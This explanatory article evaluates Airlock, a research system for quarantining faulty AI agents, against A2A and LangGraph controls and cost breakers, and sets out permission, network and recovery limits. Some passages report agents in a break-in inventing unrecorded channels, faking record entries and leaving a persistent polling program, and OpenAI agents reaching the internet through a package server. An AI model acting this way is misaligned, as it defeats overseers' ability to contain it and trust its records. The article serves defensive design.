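One test used a simulated household service with a corrupted schedule. The alert came 15 seconds after an assistant started using the schedule. By then the assistant had typically sent seven faulty lamp commands, and it would send 13 more unless stopped. Blocking the schedule at its source had no effect, because the assistant had already read it. Blocking every device stopped the faulty commands, but also stopped an unrelated agent that was working correctly. Both versions of Airlock stopped all the remaining faulty commands without interrupting the unrelated agent.

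Zhan and colleagues also compared Airlock with the built-in controls of A2A, Google's protocol for communication between agents, and of LangGraph.

| Control | Runs with no faulty action after the alert | Healthy work kept without redoing it (median) |
|---|---|---|
| A2A, cancel the faulty agent | 12 of 42 | 94% |
| A2A, cancel all agents | 42 of 42 | 0% |
| LangGraph, cancel the run | 18 of 18 | 0% |
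| LangGraph, return to an earlier state | 18 of 18 | 16% |
| Airlock, full quarantine | 42 of 42 | 83% |
| Airlock, optimised cut | 42 of 42 | 100% |

Returning LangGraph to an earlier state repeated 25 outside actions, which would be serious if they were payments. The gap between the two versions of Airlock is less certain than the medians suggest. In matched pairs of runs, the difference averaged only 2.9 percentage points and could easily be due to chance. The optimised cut had a clear advantage when faulty agents kept starting new tasks, because it kept all the healthy work while the quarantine kept 54%.

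In tests with real language models and lamps, the model that read a corrupted calendar entry accepted it every time. Neither version of Airlock let a wrong protected action through after the alert.

Keeping an agent running does not always help. In the household test, the optimised cut let the assistant keep answering questions because replies did not count as protected actions. After the late alert, it gave an average of about 33 answers based on the corrupted schedule and no correct ones. The company has to decide in advance which outputs need protection.

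#### What it assumes

The comparisons started with an alert that correctly identified the fault. In a separate test, Airlock's own detectors caught 35 of 36 faults, but those faults involved agents exceeding their permissions or time limits, which is much easier to detect than a plausible wrong date. Airlock also assumes that agents don't try to evade it and that all their communication passes through its programs.

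Zhan and colleagues use the Hugging Face incident to show why containment matters, but the agents in it broke both assumptions. They invented channels that nobody had planned to record, and at least 7% of the agents whose records METR examined had faked some entries. The incident was also much too large for the prototype. In simulated runs with 63 agents at 63 sites, records reached the controller up to 91 seconds late, and 21 of the 22 runs had at least one faulty action after the alert.

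Airlock lifts its temporary blocks automatically, but it does not restore removed permissions, and a full quarantine holds faulty data permanently. Zhan and colleagues leave "post-incident endorsement", presumably a way to approve held material for reuse, to future work. A person seems the natural choice to make that decision, because an error such as a wrong date does not go away with time.

#### Airlock and a cost breaker compared

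| Fault | $50 spending limit | Airlock |
|---|---|---|
| An agent repeats a query all night | Stops it at $50 | Stops it only if it exceeds a separate quota or time limit |
| Five agents act on a corrupted calendar entry | Does not trip | Blocks their remaining protected actions after an alert |
| An agent deletes a database that it has permission to delete | Does not trip | Blocks it only if an alert comes first |
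| Agents cooperate through a hidden channel | Caps their spending | Cannot trace what they share |

The two could work together. If a breaker trips because a broken tool keeps returning nonsense, tracing which agents read its results would show which others to freeze. Budgets can also help Airlock choose what to cut. In a check on recorded data, Zhan and colleagues estimated how much computing work would be lost by removing a permission, based on what the agent could still do within its remaining budget. Their estimates had a correlation of 0.7 with the actual loss, compared with 0.13 for the simpler estimate that Airlock uses.

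### Limits that a breaker needs beside it

Permissions are the best protection against harms that take one step. The refund company's checker needs to read orders but never to delete them. A database login that can't delete anything would block a deletion regardless of its cost.

The payer needs permission to pay, so the company can narrow that permission but not remove it. It could allow refunds of up to $100 each, and only to the card the customer paid with. The gateway could also reserve the amount of each refund, as it does the cost of each model call, and stop the payer when a run's refunds reach $3,000. Similar counters could limit how many records an agent reads or how many emails it sends. These measures limit the harm directly, without relying on the cost of the model calls behind it.

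Network limits protect people outside the company, because its permission settings don't cover their systems. OpenAI's agents had no direct route to the internet, but the package server did, and the agents found a way to send requests through it. A list of approved servers is therefore not enough unless the company also checks what each server can reach. OpenAI now requires two independent layers of network isolation for high-risk work, so that a single flaw should not let an agent reach the internet.

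A company can make some harmful actions reversible. A deleted record can stay in a holding area for 30 days, and a payment can wait an hour before it leaves the bank. The delay gives people or monitoring software time to notice a mistake. Nothing can recall a leaked file, so the company has to prevent leaks through permissions and network limits. A person can approve in advance each irreversible action that an agent needs to take. For this to work, the software also has to hold back parallel branches, which Khan found often keep running.

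The company also needs a way to stop everything quickly, including programs that an agent has already started elsewhere. During the break-in, agents left a program on Hugging Face's machines that checked for new instructions every five seconds and could keep doing so without calling a model. OpenAI is building tools to shut down whole groups of tests at once, and to end a test automatically if alerted staff don't respond.

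The controls a company needs besides a spending limit depend on what its agents can access. If an agent only reads public documents and writes drafts in a sealed sandbox, running up a bill is one of the few ways it can do damage, so a spending limit covers much of the risk. The company should set permissions, network limits and recovery procedures before it gives that agent a payment login or access to customer records, because the agent could then do serious harm with its first call.
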